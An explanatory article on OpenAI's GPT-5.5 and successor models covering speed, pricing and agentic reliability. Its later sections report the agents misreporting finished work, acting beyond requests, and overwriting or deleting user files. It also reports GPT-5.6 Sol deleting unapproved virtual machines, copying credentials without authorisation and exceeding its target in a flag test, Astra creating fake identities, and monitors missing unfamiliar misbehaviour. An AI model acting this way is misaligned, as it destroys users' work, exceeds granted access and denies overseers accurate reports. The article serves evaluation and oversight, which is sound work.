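GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 can therefore take different amounts of time to finish a task, even at the same speed per token. In the Codex agent at medium effort, both took about seven minutes per task. But in Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which used a different harness, GPT-5.5 took more than twice as long as GPT-5.4 on average.

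Larger and more capable models are often slower to run, and OpenAI described matching GPT-5.4's speed with GPT-5.5 as an engineering problem. It designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, each of which links 72 graphics chips. It trained the model on these systems and also runs it on them.

OpenAI also changed how those chips divide work among their computing cores. It had previously split the requests on each chip into a fixed number of pieces so that the cores would have similar amounts to do. But a chip handles requests of very different sizes at once, and no single number suits every mixture, so some cores could sit idle while others were still busy. OpenAI's engineers used the Codex agent to analyse several weeks of real traffic and write rules that choose how to split the work based on the requests. OpenAI says this made token generation more than 20% faster.

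OpenAI presents the result as evidence that its models can help improve the systems they run on. The company's own account omits the speeds before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between the two models it closed. The change lets OpenAI produce more tokens with the same chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens in a task, and the company still doubled the price.

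Customers can pay 2.5 times as much for fast mode in the Codex agent, which generates GPT-5.5's tokens 1.5 times as quickly. OpenAI's API also has a priority tier at 2.5 times the standard price. Kan and colleagues explain that a priority tier guarantees a minimum speed, such as 50 tokens a second, met more than 99% of the time, whereas fast mode offers higher speed with a looser guarantee. In the illustration, fast mode would save less than a minute and a half of generation time on a run with 12,000 output tokens, and would not shorten the wait for tests.

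### Cost per task since GPT-5.5

OpenAI's next models used even fewer tokens, but the most capable ones cost more per token. GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July at GPT-5.5's prices, with a new charge for storing text in the cache. It used about 15,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis. By September OpenAI had cut the model's price to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

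GPT-6 Astra came out that month at $10 and $50. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it cost $7.09 per task on the Coding Agent Index at maximum effort, about 15% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored seven points higher. Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol at 2.5 times the price, which would have made it about 17% cheaper if the mix of token types had stayed the same. Many of the tokens it saved were therefore probably cached ones, which are cheaper.

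That $7.09 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's $4.33 or $4.82, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index's tasks by September. The Intelligence Index has changed as well. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on it in September and $6.24 on version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, the Korean version of its page on the model. The listed prices are the same in both, so the higher figure mostly reflects different tests.

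In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Its cached input is a fifth cheaper than GPT-5.5's, but its uncached input and output are more expensive. The illustrative run that cost $2.19 with GPT-5.5 would cost about $2.34 with GPT-6.2 Astra for the same tokens, before any charge for storing text in the cache. If GPT-6.2 Astra needed slightly fewer steps, it would be cheaper than GPT-5.5.

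## Does GPT-5.5 need less guidance, and what goes wrong without it?

GPT-5.5 keeps working on difficult jobs for longer than GPT-5.4, and several early testers found that they had to correct it less. The evidence that it understands vague requests better is weaker, and some engineers preferred to have Claude write the plan first. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes that matter more when nobody is checking its work. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it an impossible programming task, it falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

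### What would count as needing less guidance?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists at a briefing in April that GPT-5.5 was special for "how much more it can do with less guidance". Given an unclear problem, he said, it could "figure out just what needs to happen next". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, added that people would act as "orchestrators" and leave the "heavy lifting" to AI models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026) carries the AFP news agency's report of the briefing.

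The claim that GPT-5.5 needs less guidance covers several abilities. A model might understand vague requests better, choose its next step more sensibly, ask fewer questions, or finish more often without correction. It can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that never asks questions interrupts the user less, but it may work for an hour on the wrong thing. Even if it understands the request perfectly, it may stop halfway and wait to be told to continue.

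A fair test would run GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same jobs twice, once with full instructions and once with only a sentence or two. Both models would use the same harness and effort setting. The testers would decide beforehand what counts as a good result, including requirements that the short instructions omit but a sensible colleague would infer. They would count how often a person had to answer a question, correct a mistake or restart the work, and record anything the agent did that nobody had asked for.

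Whether GPT-5.5 needs less guidance depends on how much each model's completion rate falls when the instructions get shorter. Suppose GPT-5.4 completed 60% of the jobs with full instructions and 40% with sparse ones, and GPT-5.5 completed 75% and 55%. GPT-5.5 would do more with less guidance, as Brockman said, but it would depend on guidance as much as GPT-5.4, because both rates would fall by 20 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 instead completed 70% with sparse instructions, its rate would fall by only five points, which would be good evidence that it needs less guidance.

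Such a test needs many jobs. With 100 separate jobs for each combination of model and instructions, and success rates near 60%, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 10 points, so it would have to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant. Using the same jobs for every combination would lower that threshold somewhat.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 doesn't compare how much guidance it and GPT-5.4 need, but the benchmarks offer a rough substitute. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 was far larger on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro, which has much longer instructions. This would be expected if GPT-5.5 needed less guidance. But the two benchmarks differ in several other ways, so the length of the instructions may explain little of the difference in gains.

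### What early testers found

OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and chose which comments to publish. The most informative is Dan Shipper's trial with his broken app, in which only GPT-5.5 matched his engineer's solution. The trial mainly tests whether a model can choose the right next step, because the hard part was seeing that the app needed a partial rewrite rather than another small repair. OpenAI doesn't publish Shipper's request, so it's unclear how much its wording helped.

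Another engineer asked GPT-5.5 to redesign the comment system of a collaborative text editor and returned to a nearly complete stack of 12 diffs. A diff is a set of code changes that a colleague can review, and each diff in a stack builds on the one before. Dividing a redesign this way takes planning as well as persistence. But "nearly complete" could mean an hour or a week of further work, and OpenAI doesn't report trying GPT-5.4 on the same job. Other engineers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5 needed surprisingly little correction and anticipated the need for tests and reviews without being prompted.

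Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that GPT-5.5 "stays on task for significantly longer without stopping early". That would mean fewer interruptions for users, even if the model understood their requests no better than before.

In some of OpenAI's examples, the user gave a lot of guidance, all of it at the start. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki built an app for exploring curved surfaces from a single prompt in 11 minutes. His prompt is well over a hundred words long, specifies the contents of each window, and names the theorem the app should use. The prompt for a 3D view of the Artemis II moon mission includes a picture of the desired result and an instruction to keep testing until the app matches the picture. These examples show that GPT-5.5 can follow a detailed request without further help, but they don't show that it can handle a vague one.

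Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-5.5 Review*, described a similar limit after using the model before its release. He found that it kept working until a job was done if he gave it a clear goal, enough context and a way to check the result. For security reviews, he considered "is this secure?" too vague and recommended naming the kinds of flaw to look for. He found the improvement hard to notice on ordinary programming because the previous models already handled it well.

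Staff at Shipper's company disagreed about GPT-5.5 in the company's review, Every's *Vibe Check* (2026). Mike Taylor would choose it for jobs he didn't want to supervise closely. Kieran Klaassen liked many of the details in its product work but said the whole could feel random. He wanted it to be better at starting from scratch and filling in unspecified details.

The review also found that GPT-5.5 asks more questions and spends more time planning, especially at xhigh effort. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, which says GPT-5.5 asks for less guidance. The two accounts may reflect different tasks or settings. More questions also don't necessarily mean more supervision, since a few good ones at the start can prevent many corrections later.

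Every also ran its own benchmark, in which a model has to rewrite a badly made codebase as a senior engineer would. GPT-5.5's best run at xhigh scored 62.5. Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s, and human senior engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s. But GPT-5.5 did best when it followed a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, so its top score may partly reflect Opus's planning. This is some evidence that GPT-5.5 still benefits from guidance on a large job, though Every doesn't say how many runs it made with and without the plan.

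### Reading instructions too literally

Engineers at SemiAnalysis, which published Kan and colleagues' article, found the same division of labour useful. Some had Claude plan and start new features, then used GPT-5.5 in the Codex agent to solve the hard problems and fix bugs. They complained that Codex took their short, hasty instructions too literally and was worse than Claude Code at working out what they meant. The firm still judged GPT-5.5 better than every other model at some tasks.

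An OpenAI employee who posts as roon publicly agreed that the model was still mediocre at inferring intent. The mathematician Daniel Litt replied that he liked literal readings. When he asked GPT-5.2 for line-by-line comments on a draft, it commented on every line. He found GPT-5.2 more literal than GPT-5.4. Whether literal reading is a fault depends on how carefully the user writes.

These engineers mostly compared GPT-5.5 with Claude. Their complaints suggest that GPT-5.5 was not the best model for vague requests, but it may still have handled them better than GPT-5.4 did.

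Users also noticed the opposite tendency, to make larger changes than expected. According to The AI Daily Brief, Shipper admired the model's "assertiveness to go delete a bunch of files" and start again where Opus would patch the existing code. This is useful when the files are beyond repair and someone has saved a copy, but an unsupervised agent that misjudges the files can destroy good work.

### Does GPT-5.5 make better decisions, or just keep going?

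The system card includes tests that come closer to Brockman's unclear problems. In one, OpenAI gave models 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%, but not significantly higher than GPT-5.4. It was also less reliable on the bugs that OpenAI estimated would take a person longest.

A harder test has 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The models had to find the cause in old code, logs and experimental data. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 5.8%. Neither test is evidence that GPT-5.5 is much better than its predecessors at working out what has gone wrong.

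The evidence that GPT-5.5 persists is stronger. OpenAI tested it on 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and it succeeded in 14, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 11. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence. But each model had 16 tries at each attack and needed only one success. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would still pass 81% of the time, so a pass doesn't mean that a user could rely on a single run.

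Outside evaluators also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long jobs but still failed often. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 11 long attack scenarios. Their average success rates were 26% and 9%, respectively. The UK AI Security Institute used a simulated 32-step attack that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 never did.

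OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used software for days at a time. The model produced credible leads, but with supervision and redirection. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, which is a large part of deciding what needs to happen next. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 was limited in how well it stayed coherent and kept to a goal during internal use.

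These results suggest that GPT-5.5 improved more in endurance than in judgement. OpenAI's Expert-SWE result also suggests that endurance improved, though its estimates of task length are doubtful.

### False reports of finished work

The table brings together the card's main measurements of how the models behave when working alone.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported finishing an impossible task (lower is better) | 10% | 7% | 29% |
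| Avoided destructive actions | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Undid its own changes perfectly | 1% | 18% | 52% |
| Preserved the user's work while doing so | 8% | 53% | 57% |
| Followed confirmation rules for payments | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Followed them for high-stakes messages | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Followed them in other cases | 91% | 94% | 94% |

The first row comes from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo tested a version of GPT-5.5 representative of the final one for covert actions, in which a model misrepresents or conceals something that users or developers would consider important. GPT-5.5 took covert actions only on the impossible programming task. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, but a gap of 22 points would be statistically significant with 50 attempts per model.

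Falsely reporting success does more harm than admitting failure. A user who has left the agent alone for three hours may have only its closing message to judge whether they need to step in, so a false one can lead them to start the next job with broken code. The coding benchmarks don't measure this harm, because their tests check only the code.

Suppose 10 of the 200 jobs a company gives the agent are impossible as written, perhaps because they depend on a service that no longer exists. At Apollo's rates, GPT-5.5 would falsely report success on about three of the 10, and GPT-5.4 on fewer than one. These estimates don't cover jobs that are possible but hard, where the rate could be quite different. In either case, users can protect themselves by running checks that don't rely on the agent's own report.

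GPT-5.5's written reasoning also showed at least moderate signs of recognising that it was in a test in 22.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, such results understate the problem. Apollo did not find evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models.

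OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations.

### Deleting and overwriting other people's work

OpenAI tests for destructive actions by putting a user's changes in a project and giving the model a task there. The model should finish the task without overwriting those changes. GPT-5.5 scored 90%, the best result so far, but only four points above GPT-5.4's.

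According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had tested and released the earlier models with extra prompts that encouraged them to be careful, so GPT-5.5's good score came partly from written guidance. The score also did not measure whether the model completed its task. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 again, the model left the user's data alone in 88% of attempts, but it both left the data alone and completed the task correctly in only 44%.

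Undoing work is harder because the agent has to keep track of who changed what. An agent might edit a dozen files over an afternoon while the user corrects a line in one of them. If the user then asks the agent to undo its changes, restoring the whole project to its earlier state would also remove the user's correction.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this, and the share of perfect reversals rose from 18% to 52%. But the model preserved the user's work only four percentage points more often than GPT-5.4, and still failed in 43% of cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases with long histories, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. It is still safer to save a copy before leaving the agent alone in a project that others are editing.

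### Confirmation rules and unrequested actions

OpenAI's instructions to a model operating a computer include rules about which actions need the user's approval. Developers can supply their own version. GPT-5.5 followed these rules about as well as GPT-5.4, and its two-point drop on high-stakes messages may be due to chance.

A score of 94% is less reassuring for a long job than for a single action. If a job required ten decisions about whether to ask for confirmation, and the model had an independent 94% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right in only 54% of jobs. Real situations may be easier than the test cases, but longer jobs still give the model more chances to make a mistake.

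OpenAI also looked for cases where the models did more than a user had asked for. It took records of its own staff's work with coding agents, cut each one off before the last turn, and had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. Another program imitated the responses of outside tools, so the models couldn't change any real systems. The imitation was convincing enough that when GPT-5.4 was shown a genuine record and a simulated one, it picked the genuine one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

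An automatic monitor then graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on the kind of code changes it could make, or started changing things when the user had only asked a question. These increases bear on Brockman's claim because a person watching could stop the model quickly, but a person who came back later might have to undo hours of work.

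The monitor may also have missed some serious cases. On 21 real examples that OpenAI's staff had rated level 3, it gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. But when OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases that highly. It still rated 95% of them level 2 or above, but human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers', so these rates aren't estimates for the public.

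### Answering when unsure

Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of those and did not commit to an answer for the rest.

GPT-5.5's overall score on the same test shows how different the two figures are. It scored 20, which Artificial Analysis calculates by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If A is the percentage it got right, the percentage it got wrong is 0.86 × (100 − A), and the difference is 20. That gives about 57% right, 37% wrong and 6% without a definite answer. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 61% of the time.

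So the model knows a lot but rarely admits that it doesn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 both had higher overall scores.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each reply.

A wrong guess can do more damage when the agent is less supervised, because it goes unnoticed for longer. The agent should ask when (1 − p)L is greater than q, where p is the chance that its guess is right, L is the time lost if the guess is wrong, and q is the time a question takes. If a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess takes four minutes to fix, the agent should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. If nobody notices the mistake until it has wasted two hours, the agent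 should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

Coding agents can often look up a fact or run a test, which makes their guesses safer than answers from memory. An agent will usually see an error if it guesses wrong about how a library works, but a wrong guess about a company's refund policy can cost money even if the code passes every test.

### How later models handled the limits of a task

GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI repeated its simulation in July, Sol took level 3 actions more often, though absolute rates remained low. OpenAI now defined level 3 actions as ones that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

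In one case inside OpenAI, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it was looking, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. In another case, when a job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised using those credentials.

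OpenAI suspected that greater persistence at the highest effort settings was part of the cause, and it saw stronger effects when a prompt emphasised persistence. Truell had praised GPT-5.5's persistence. OpenAI advised people to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks, which is rather different from Brockman's message in April.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI later said its production safeguards would have prevented this. After the break-in, the company built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. The test used difficult problems from ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A model normally proves it has succeeded by obtaining a piece of secret text called a flag. OpenAI planted an extra flag in the software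 surrounding the test, so a model that took it had gone outside its target.

OpenAI chose tasks that tempt a model to cheat and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on them without production safeguards. Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.5, so the 48% is not an estimate of GPT-5.5's behavior.

Astra's result of zero failures also calls for some caution. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the monitor still flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour, though about half as often as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that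 outside evaluators had seen Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

Automatic checks can replace some human supervision. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Sol's failure rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% when a separate system reviewed the model's actions, and Astra's fell from 2.4% to 1.8%.

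OpenAI also changed how its models ask for help. Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. In the Codex agent, it can keep working on other parts of the job while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a sensible assumption on minor points but waits before making a consequential decision.
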